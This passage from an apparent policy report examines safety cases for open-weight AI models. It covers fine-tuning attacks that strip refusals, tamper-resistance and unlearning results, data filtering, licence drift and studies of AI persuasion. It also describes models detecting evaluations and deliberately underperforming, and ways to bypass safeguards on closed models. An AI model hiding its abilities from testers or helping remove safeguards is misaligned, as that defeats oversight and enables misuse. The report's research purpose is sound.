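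*dangerous ability* = *accuracy* × *compliance*

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless topics that the model gets right. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that it answers instead of refusing.

Dombrowski and colleagues applied this to Meta's Llama-3 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on biology rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. The models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests when they had safeguards, but complied with up to 95% without them. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% for every model, the gap would be about 0.50 for the smallest (0.55 × 0.90) and about 0.77 for the largest (0.85 × 0.90).

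The gap widened with model size in both Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, because larger models know more and removing the safeguards did little to reduce that knowledge. With safeguards on, the measure stayed below 0.05 for most of the Llama models at every size. A developer that tested only safeguarded models would have seen no increase in danger with size, even though modified copies became more dangerous. Tse and colleagues want developers to estimate the gap before training, when they choose a model's size.

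The trend is more reliable than the exact numbers. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that knows nothing about biology would get about 25% right by guessing, and with 95% compliance it would score 0.24. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product of accuracy and compliance is only a proxy, and that models may be worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones used to measure accuracy. They studied only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning.

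For disinformation, the gap can be close to zero even when the ability is high. If a safeguarded model already complies with every request for the forty complaints, removing its safeguards adds nothing. The gap could also be zero because the model can't write at all, or because every attack on its safeguards failed. A developer should therefore report the scores before and after modification as well as the gap between them.

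### When to repeat the test

A worst-case result applies to one model, tested at one time with one set of tools. Tse and colleagues want developers to retest the affected parts whenever there is a material change in the training data, the later stages of training, the model's architecture, its use of tools, its ability to act as an agent or how the developer releases it. A change in release includes a company testing a model for a paid service and later deciding to publish the weights. The model is the same, but those tests included filters and account bans that an attacker with the weights would not face.

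Small changes late in development can also matter. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, which they say had similar abilities to the released one. This is practical because hostile training takes time and developers often adjust a model until just before release. A reviewer can reasonably ask the developer to repeat a few of the most important tests on the exact files it will publish.

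A comparison with rival models can become outdated even if the tested model stays the same. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so its results compare gpt-oss with only one of the three rival open-weight models. Before testing starts, the developer could set a time limit on comparisons, say 60 days, and rerun them if the launch slips past it. Rerunning existing tests on a new rival model takes far fewer resources than repeating the hostile training.

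### How the test can mislead

Testers are most likely to err by trying less hard than a real attacker would. Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short in this way, because their training data were fairly small and left out some skills, their supporting software was simple, and they did not retrain the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. The developer also has an interest in a low score, since a high one may stop the launch.

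Plots of score against effort can reveal this problem. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the testers have not found the highest score the model can reach. METR asked for plots showing whether the model did better when it used more computing power to answer. OpenAI supplied them for one evaluation, where the extra computing power made no difference. This suggests that OpenAI tested the model far enough on that evaluation, but only for that kind of effort. METR also asked how many failures came from refusals and how many from lack of ability.

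The method used to attack a model can lower its test score. Dombrowski and colleagues found that fine-tuning a Llama model to comply typically lowered the quality of its answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while another technique left it almost unchanged. A team that used only fine-tuning might mistake this damage for a limit of the model. To check for this, the developer can give the same weights to an outside team and see whether it gets a higher score. The developer can also train a harmless skill into a copy of the model, hide that skill, and ask the testers to recover it. If they can't, their failure to find dangerous abilities is weak evidence that none exist.

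Tools developed after a model's release can make it more capable without changing its weights. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, the copies often failed for reasons unrelated to hacking: they misjudged time limits, mishandled their tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. Better software around the model might correct some of those faults. Casper and colleagues call such hidden potential a "capability overhang" and say researchers understand it poorly for open-weight models.

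A developer can't test a model with tools that don't exist yet, but it can measure how much older models gained from tools that came out after their release. Suppose an older open-weight model completed 40% of a set of tasks at release, and the same weights complete 55% a year later with the best public tools. The developer then has grounds for adding about 15 points to the new model's score for each year its safety case covers. One older model gives only a rough estimate, so the developer should use several and take the larger gains seriously. If the new model's score rises faster after release than the developer allowed for, the allowance was too small.

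Models can also recognise that they are in a test and behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined 15 open-weight models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. The researchers could tell from a model's internal activity whether it was processing a test or ordinary use, and the distinction was clearer in larger models. They warn that models could conceal dangerous abilities during testing. The result shows that the information is present inside the models, but it does not prove that the models act on it.

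Hostile fine-tuning makes it harder for a model to hide an ability, because it rewards the model for succeeding at the task. This gives some protection against concealment. Testers can also present the same task once as an obvious examination and once as ordinary work. A model that does consistently worse in the examination may be underperforming deliberately. A sudden improvement after very little training on harmless tasks, which the model has no reason to refuse, would also suggest that the ability was already there. For disinformation, testers could ask the model to run accounts on a replica of a social network, first with the word "evaluation" in its instructions and then with a client's name and a deadline.

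## Judging which safeguards still count once weights are public

A worst-case test shows what a model can do after someone removes its safeguards. The developer may still want to argue that removing them is hard, or that most users will never try. In a safety case, a safeguard's credit is the reduction in estimated risk that the developer claims for it. Once the weights are public, that credit depends on how hard it would be for one capable person to remove the safeguard and share the result, and on how many people will keep using the original version.

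### Refusals and bundled filters

The American AI company Thinking Machines states in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that developers cannot treat refusals as a durable safeguard for an open-weight release. Before releasing its own open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, the company trained copies to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open-weight models do. A developer can use a result like this to support a claim of low marginal risk, but the refusals contribute nothing to that claim. The company describes training the copies only to comply, whereas OpenAI also trained copies of gpt-oss to get better at biology and hacking. The Inkling test may therefore understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

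A safety case can still give refusals some credit for users who run the original model and don't try to get around them. For example, a shop that uses the unmodified model for customer service benefits if the model refuses when a customer asks for something vile.

Some developers also publish the weights with a filter, a separate program that checks prompts or answers. Casper and colleagues call such filters trivial to disable, because whoever runs the model can leave them out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* agrees, but says they are still useful against accidents and unsophisticated misusers, and as ready-made parts for companies that build products. A developer can therefore claim credit for a bundled filter only in services known to run it, and not against the contractor with the forty accounts, who will not install it.

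### Training meant to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. In one approach, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights to make that attack less effective.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well such safeguards survive tampering in 21 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened. They subjected each model to nine kinds of tampering, ranging from deliberate removal of safeguards to ordinary customisation on harmless data. For each pairing of model and method, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result, as a patient attacker would.

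A grader scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. A result counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a broad knowledge test. Without that limit, the search would have favoured models that complied with harmful requests but performed poorly on other tasks. When the team lifted it, one model's knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%.

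Every model reached a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 billion or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Of the five hardened versions, the one made with a method called TAR lowered the worst-case score most, from 0.88 to about 0.76. But even before any tampering, that version scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, against 0.45 for the undefended model. Eight points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Publishing a less capable model might reduce the danger just as much, so a developer should compare the two options before claiming credit for the defence.

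Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. They then weakened one attack to at most 64 training steps on data that was only 2% harmful, and tuned two of the defences against it. The defences helped more against this weaker attack. One of them lowered the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Against the full-strength attack, the score stayed at 0.82 or higher in every case.

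The weakened attack resembles what happens when a company fine-tunes a model on its own records without noticing a few bad examples among them. Tamper-resistant training might therefore support a claim about careless users, if the developer has tested that case. It provides almost no support for a claim about people who are trying to remove the safeguards.

The main tests stopped at 8 billion parameters, whereas GLM-5.3 has 753 billion, according to its model card, *GLM-5.3*. In preliminary runs, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters scored 0.86 and 0.93, so size alone did not protect them. A convincing answer scores well whether or not it is correct. The results are strong evidence that refusals don't last, but they don't show how much harm a model stripped of them could do.

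### Why developers report more resistance than outsiders find

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR and presented it as the first method to withstand the red-team tests its developers chose. Later that year, Qi and colleagues found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues cite that finding and a similar one by another team to explain why they left TAR out of their experiments.

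Casper and colleagues also found that researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, but when other teams attack these defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps. Part of this gap may come from the difference in units. A training step usually processes several examples at once, so 10,000 examples in batches of 16 amount to only 625 steps. A developer should report the number of examples, the number of steps and the cost of the attack.

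The number of settings a tester tries also matters. Suppose 5% of the possible settings for an attack would break a safeguard. A tester who tries one setting at random has a 95% chance of seeing the safeguard hold. A tester who tries 40 has about a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of seeing it hold every time. Even if both report their results honestly, the first would usually call the safeguard durable.

Developers also tend to test a defence against the kind of attack they trained it to resist. Casper and colleagues note that several well-known methods train against only a narrow class of tampering. A developer can avoid this problem by finishing the weights before an outside team chooses the attacks. TamperBench is public, so the outside team doesn't have to start from scratch. Casper helped write all three of the recent papers discussed here, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between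 separate groups would be.

### Unlearning

In unlearning, a developer trains a finished model to lose knowledge it already has. Dombrowski and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can restore "unlearned" abilities, and Casper and colleagues found that attackers have consistently undone such methods within dozens of training steps. O'Brien and colleagues think this may be because late training rarely changes how a model stores knowledge deep inside, leaving it for fine-tuning to recover. So even if an unlearned model fails every question on a subject, that may not be enough to support an inability argument once anyone can fine-tune it.

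They tested one such method, circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. It worked well on the unmodified model, but fine-tuning rapidly made it ineffective, even on ordinary encyclopaedia articles not chosen for their biology content.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false facts about dangerous biology. They rewrote thousands of documents to contain errors and mixed them into the last stage of training. This often raised the models' scores on that subject. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better on a multiple-choice test.

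A reviewer can check for hidden knowledge by measuring how quickly an unlearned model relearns the subject. If it takes 50 training steps, and a similar model that never saw the material needs thousands, unlearning probably left most of the knowledge in place. Without a comparison of this kind, a safety case should give unlearning no more credit than refusals.

### Leaving material out of the training data

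A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing documents that contain it from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this with biology knowledge that serves as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of relevant biology words. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. In the milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage of training and cleared those that looked harmless, so the team removed about 5% of that stage's documents instead of 9%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered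 one on unrelated subjects.

The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on documents about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with defences added after training. The test ended there, so it did not measure how much fine-tuning would be needed to overcome the filtering. Fine-tuning on unrelated text restored none of the knowledge.

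Ten thousand steps is not a large obstacle, since the attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, or roughly $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training data could be harder for an attacker to get. They used 24,453 documents from a research collection that, with its tests, cost over $200,000 to create, and documents about real weapons could be harder still to assemble. A safety case that credits filtering should therefore estimate what the missing documents would cost an attacker and check whether anyone has already published a suitable set.

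The filtered models did well on the same kind of question when the prompt included a passage that contained the answer, so filtering failed as a safeguard in that case. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can connect it to a search tool, so a developer can't assume that the model will have only its training to draw on.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with a search tool could find the information without the model, which limits the uplift. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search more effectively than novices, so a model that lacks knowledge of a subject might also search it badly. They know of no test of this in large models. Until someone runs one, a developer can claim that filtering keeps the information out of the model's own knowledge, but not that it prevents the model from helping a user.

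Adding circuit breaking to filtering stopped the models from using a supplied passage, at least while the weights stayed unchanged. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. This matters for any safety case that relies on layers of defence, because a second safeguard adds nothing if it fails against the same attacks as the first. If two safeguards each fail against 10% of attacks, only 1% of attacks defeat both when the failures are independent, but 10% do when both fail against the same attacks.

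In Deep Ignorance, too, researchers tested their own defence, using small models and multiple-choice questions, but they published the models so others can attack them. Results elsewhere have varied. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, and they think it unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, would need much stricter filtering. Thinking Machines adds that a model that reasons well enough might work out the filtered-out facts.

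### Why filtering does little against disinformation

Filtering training data suits precise knowledge found in a small share of the documents, such as a laboratory procedure. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish such knowledge from propensities, which are general tendencies, such as writing abusively or going along with harmful requests, that a model can show without knowing any rare facts. When two other teams removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts. One proposed explanation is that a model has to have seen bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

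A model learns to write the forty complaints from restaurant reviews, letters to newspapers and arguments between neighbours. A developer can't remove this text from the training data without making the model worse at ordinary writing. Removing only political text would leave the model unable to explain an election to a voter.

The few specific facts in the campaign would be absent from the training data anyway, so the contractor types in the name of the polling station, the date and the candidate he wants to hurt. Filtering failed even for biology when the missing information was supplied in the prompt. An attacker who wanted to train a model to write better propaganda would also find enough documents, because political posts are plentiful and free to copy. A developer can reasonably take credit for filtering in the biological part of its safety case, but not in the part on disinformation.

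### Safeguards lost by accident

Hossain and colleagues also measured how much fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safeguards. After this fine-tuning, the undefended Llama model with 8 billion parameters had an average harmfulness score of 0.35, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering. Harmless fine-tuning did less damage, but the people doing it had no reason to check whether it had weakened the safeguards. One defence, CRL, lowered the score after harmless fine-tuning to 0.26 but did not change the average after malicious tampering.

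Even compressing a model can weaken its safeguards. Many people run quantised copies, which store each parameter less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Casper and colleagues list quantisation among the changes known to impair safety. The model card for GLM-5.3 lists 37 quantised copies and three fine-tuned ones, so most of the listed variants are a kind people usually make for convenience.

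Changes can also build up as people modify copies of copies. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the hosting site Hugging Face, found that 7% of downloads went to models that had been modified at least twice. A refusal rate measured on the original model may be wrong for these copies, even if nobody who modified them meant any harm.

Before release, developers can test whether ordinary changes to the model unintentionally weaken its refusals. They can fine-tune it on a few typical harmless datasets, compress it in the usual ways and report the refusal rate after each change. They can also publish the refusal test with the weights, so that a hospital that adapts the model to its records can rerun the test afterwards. A safety case could then give partial credit to refusals in customised products, based on how much the refusal rate fell in these tests.

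### Licence terms in modified copies

A licence can forbid election propaganda, but most of the popular open-weight models have no such term in theirs. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the top 500 carry permissive licences, which are incompatible with limits on use. Another 17.8% have custom licences with rules on acceptable use, and 3.4% are Google's Gemma models, which have a separate use policy. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that models with such rules account for a growing share of downloads.

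Some of these models use a Responsible AI Licence, which prohibits specified harmful uses. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) explains that anyone who publishes a modified copy must generally pass the restrictions on. In practice, people often drop such terms.

*AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) examined 908,449 models with a recorded link to a parent or a descendant. In 13.2% of them, the publisher failed to carry over mandatory restrictions from an earlier model, for example by relabelling a modified Llama 3 with the permissive Apache licence. Some of these restrictions are unrelated to misuse. The 908,449 models also include some whose parents had no restrictions, so the failure rate among models that had restrictions to pass on is higher than 13.2%.

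*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers about two million models, found a similar drift from restrictive licences to permissive ones. In some cases, a ban on commercial use gave way to the MIT licence, which allows almost anything. The Gemma licence requires anyone who shares a modified copy to include the agreement, but *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* found that half the models made directly from Gemma and from models with unclassified licences had lost their licence information.

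The original terms may still apply to a copy that has lost its licence label, but the next person to download it may never learn of them. Others may know the terms and ignore them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, counted 25 web applications built on uncensored models whose licences restrict commercial use.

*Don't Trust the Label* (2026) warns rights holders that "a restrictive license is not enforcement" and advises them to add contracts or control who gets access. A licence is most useful against an identifiable company with assets and a reason to avoid court, though even then its wording matters. GLM-5.3's licence requires a safety review only of organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service, so a small hosting company could rent it to the contractor without any review. A developer can claim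 credit for a licence where it can name the companies bound by it and show that it checks on them.

### Staged and gated release

Before publishing the weights, a developer can offer the model to selected users, or to everyone through a service it controls. During this period, the developer can still decide against open release.

Z.AI used a short version of this approach for GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026, Axios reported, it announced that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Z.AI released the weights on the evening of 28 August, after two weeks of additional safety assessment.

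Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards even after the delay. In its model card, Z.AI reports that the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected and gives its scores on several hacking tests, but describes no safeguards. The card also shows 410,074 downloads in a month, so a correction would now come too late for many copies.

The delay did give defenders some time. Z.AI reported in August that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Two weeks is not long for software maintainers, many of them volunteers, to fix that many flaws and get the updates to users. A safety case could count the fixes defenders had made by 28 August as a benefit of the delay. It could also count stronger safeguards, but only if Z.AI published test results from before and after the two weeks.

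Thinking Machines proposes a longer route, with four kinds of access before open release:

- Defenders use the model early, to find weaknesses and repair their systems.
- Vetted defenders fine-tune it on the company's computers, to build tools that detect or block attacks.
- Vetted safety researchers examine its weights and internal workings.
- The public uses it under monitoring, so that the company can see patterns of misuse before it gives up control.

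At each stage, Thinking Machines would choose the most open form of access that the evidence supports, so it does not treat the stages as a fixed sequence that must end in publication. Fine-tuning through a service lets people adapt a model while the provider can still monitor their use and cut off their access. Thinking Machines runs such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this stage. It admits that it has not settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, or how to measure whether society is ready.

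Without answers to those questions, a developer could complete every stage on schedule without learning anything that changed its mind. A staged release should count as a safeguard only if the developer writes down beforehand which findings would stop it. For example, it could commit to delaying publication if testers used the fine-tuning service to train a copy that ran forty believable accounts for a month.

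Technical options between open and closed release are less developed. Casper and colleagues describe keeping part of a model on the developer's server, but nobody knows how easily outsiders could reconstruct the missing part of a large model. Developers could also encrypt a model before publishing it, so that people can run it only on inputs the developer has encrypted for them. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, which are thousands of times smaller than GLM-5.3.

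For disinformation, monitored access would reveal careless customers who order complaints in bulk, but it would miss a contractor who waits for the weights. The developer also chooses the release date. If it publishes two weeks before an election, platforms and officials have almost no time to study what the model can do. Waiting until the day after the vote would give them until that country's next election, although another country may be about to vote.

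## Measuring how much a model adds to disinformation

Refusals and filtered training data do little to stop a propagandist who has a model's weights. For disinformation, the safety case therefore depends mostly on showing that the model adds little to what the contractor with the forty accounts could already do. No single test can measure how much the model adds, so the developer has to split its possible contribution into parts and compare each with that baseline.

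### Six ways a model might help

| Contribution | What a test could measure | State of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper content | Cost of each usable post | Easy to run |
| More persuasive content | Change in opinion or behaviour compared with a control group | Good, but mostly for conversations |
| Tailoring to audiences | Extra change when a message fits its reader | Fair, with conflicting results |
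| Translation | How often local readers spot the foreign text | None in the main persuasion experiments |
| Fake images and voices | How often people take them for real | None in the main persuasion experiments |
| Running accounts without staff | How long accounts survive and how many real people reply | None in the main persuasion experiments |

The cost of content is easy to measure but can mislead. Suppose the forty complaints are part of a £4,000 campaign that used to pay writers £400. A model that writes them for £5 makes the campaign about 10% cheaper. If £3,000 of the budget pays people to run the accounts, a model that could do that job would save far more, but the persuasion experiments don't cover running accounts.

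Reaching people also costs money. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) includes that cost in its simulations and estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with AI, compared with $100 with traditional campaign methods. It concludes that chatbots did not yet pose a substantial threat of mass persuasion, but that this could change if it became easier to expose large numbers of people to them.

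A developer could build simple tests for some of the missing parts. For translation, it could mix machine-written complaints with real ones and ask people from the district to pick out the fakes. The same design works for recorded voices. The developer should also test older models and ordinary translation software this way, as a baseline.

### What the persuasion experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, describes three experiments run between December 2024 and May 2025 with 76,977 participants in the UK, some of whom took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion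 11.8 points compared with a control group. Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence.

The forty complaints are posts, so a smaller comparison in the same work is more relevant to them. Some participants read a 200-word message written by an earlier GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The message moved its readers by 6.1 points, and the conversation moved other participants by 8.8. A month later, the effects were 3.0 points for the message and 3.2 for the conversation (Hackenburg and colleagues, supplementary tables), so the advantage of conversation had almost disappeared.

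Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues tested chatbots during real election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they randomly assigned 2,306 people to chatbots that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The chatbots slightly strengthened the views of people who already preferred the candidate being promoted, and had a stronger effect on those who opposed that candidate. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

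Newer models persuade better than skilled people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. A model limited to replies as short and slow as a debater's did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The advantage seems to come from how much information a model can put into a conversation, and a three-sentence complaint can't contain that much.

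Changes in opinion are also a poor guide to changes in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 people, in which models asked participants to sign real petitions. In the second experiment, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get a signature. A developer that measures only changes in opinion could therefore miss a model that is good at getting people to act, or at persuading them not to vote.

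Lying does not seem to make a model more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, instructing a large Llama model to use fabricated information increased its share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points but did not significantly change its effect on opinion. In the contest with debaters, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants mostly did not notice which claims were inaccurate. A propagandist can therefore use false claims without losing persuasive power. But these experiments measured opinions about policies, candidates and causes. The contractor needs people to believe in an invented event, such as a two-hour queue, and none of the experiments tested that.

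The evidence on tailoring is mixed. In the 2025 experiments, giving models information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that people rated AI messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their politics, though a high rating does not show that a message changed anyone's mind. Participants also offered more money to politicians who used such messages. None of these studies measured whether local dialect or the right street name makes a fake complaint look real.

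### Trying to manipulate, and succeeding

A model's tendency to manipulate is how often it tries to, and its success is how often those attempts change people's beliefs or behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured both for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, in nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The studies covered public policy, investments and health supplements.

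About a third of the participants read cards with one-sided arguments. The others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the other half, they gave it no such instruction and told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants could back their final view by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

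In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when told to, and in 8.8% when not told to. Both versions changed more opinions than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success. Counting manipulative replies would therefore have been a poor way to predict how many people changed their minds.

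Compared with the cards, the model did best on investments and worst on health. Results from India differed significantly from British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. A test in one country therefore leaves out most of the people an open-weight model's output might reach.

Akbulut and colleagues report success as odds ratios, which are hard to turn into numbers of people. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of changing one's mind doubled compared with reading the cards, which could be a rise from 20% to 33% or from 2% to 4%. The developer needs the underlying percentages to estimate harm. The study also covered only text in which the model manipulates its user, and did not test a model as a tool for writing an influence campaign.

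Testing whether a model tries to persuade is much easier than testing whether it succeeds, because no person has to be the target. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, researchers had models talk to a simulated user and recorded whether they tried to persuade it. A developer could rerun this test on every modified copy of a model. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) applied a similar test to a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. After the researchers fine-tuned it on harmless persuasive text, its score for unprompted persuasion on conspiracy topics rose from 23% to 59%. A company that trains a model to sell insurance might accidentally cause a similar increase.

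A low tendency to produce disinformation is useful evidence that a closed chatbot is safe for ordinary users. It is almost irrelevant to the risk from the contractor, who runs a copy of the model on his own machine and tells it what to do.

Some tests measure success with a simulated target. For its 2025 risk report, the Shanghai AI Laboratory had models try to change the opinion of a voter played by OpenAI's o4-mini, and nearly all of them succeeded more than half the time. Such a test can help a team choose which versions to try on people, but by itself it shows only that one model can change another's answer.

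### Whether a small model can catch up

Withholding the largest models would hinder propagandists only if nobody can make a small open-weight model equally persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in 2025 using Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. One method was to fine-tune the models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. In the other, the Llama model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and another model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

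| Model | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 5.9 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 6.7 |
| Llama 8B, with replies selected | 9.0 |
| Llama 405B | 7.6 |
| Llama 405B, with replies selected | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 |

With selected replies, the small model matched the older GPT-4o but remained well behind the newer one. Fine-tuning added only 0.3 points across both Llama models, a difference that could be due to chance.

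The model that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned, through OpenAI's service, on 56,283 conversations in which they had measured how far people's opinions moved. The experiment therefore does not show that a small model can do this alone. A propagandist who copied the experiment would have needed a similar set of conversations and a closed model whose operator could have refused the job.

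Those obstacles are probably lower now. The best open-weight models are far more capable than GPT-4o was, so one of them could probably learn to pick the replies, although these experiments did not test that. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that people with limited computing power could use such methods to bypass the safeguards on large closed models.

Model size still helps, but later training can matter more. In the 2025 experiments, ten times as much computing power in a model's original training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. The two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by about twice that. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) places more emphasis on size, reporting that larger models did significantly better in its test environments.

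On this evidence, a propagandist without access to the largest models would lose a few points of persuasiveness in conversation, and perhaps nothing in short posts. A worst-case test should also include reply selection. A developer that only fine-tuned the small Llama would have measured 6.7 points, while an attacker using reply selection could reach 9.0.

### Why the effects shrink outside the laboratory

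Researchers pay participants to read and answer every message, whereas the contractor's readers scroll past. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much this difference matters. They built a chatbot, had people use it for a month, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions. For eight weeks, one version quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. At the end, some users of an unmodified version had one openly persuasive conversation.

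The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In terms of a yes-or-no vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the quiet persuasion had an effect of about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation had an effect of about 21.

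Much of the difference arose because the chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw the subject mentioned. Even among those it reached, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Users of the persuasive version were also slightly more likely to find it biased and less willing to keep using it.

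This experiment imitates a company that steers its own chatbot, not a contractor with fake accounts. It still gives a reason to expect much smaller effects when people aren't paid to discuss politics. Velez and colleagues note that a company might have a larger effect if its chatbot argued more forcefully or if it trained a model specially for persuasion.

Effects also fade with time. In the study that tested debaters, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months. How much a developer should discount a measured effect for this depends on how long the effect must last to cause the harm. Voters need to believe the story about the queue only until the polls close, whereas a campaign against a policy must still influence people when the vote is held.

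Participants in most of these experiments also heard only one side. In an election, rival campaigns reply, and if both sides use equally persuasive models, their effects may partly cancel out. Officials can also correct false claims about queues by publishing the real queue times. But a false story posted an hour before the polls close may not be answered in time, so the discount again depends on the threat model.

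Someone worried about newer models can answer that AI agents now hold long conversations with many people at once. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. The chatbot in the field experiment waited for politics to come up, but an agent posing as a neighbour can write first to everyone in the district, raise politics itself, and keep the conversation going for weeks. The laboratory experiments would then resemble such a campaign fairly closely.

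An agent can only persuade people who reply. Suppose it writes to 100,000 people and 1% of them have a full conversation. If each conversation works as well as the open one in the field experiment, the agent changes about 210 answers. A weak influence that shifted the whole group by one percentage point would change 1,000. The reply rate therefore matters as much as persuasiveness, and none of these experiments measured it for an agent that hides what it is. Until someone does, a developer can't assume that the small effect found by Velez and colleagues also applies to agents.

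### Turning the results into a threshold

Google's threshold for manipulation refers to a model that can "substantially" change beliefs and behaviour. To test against a threshold like this, the developer has to replace the adverb with a number, in four steps:

1. Choose an outcome from the threat model. For the polling station, this could be the share of people who believe there is a queue, or who decide not to vote.
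2. Choose what to compare the model with.
3. Set the largest acceptable difference before anyone sees a result.
4. Test the most persuasive version an attacker could make, including one with selected replies.

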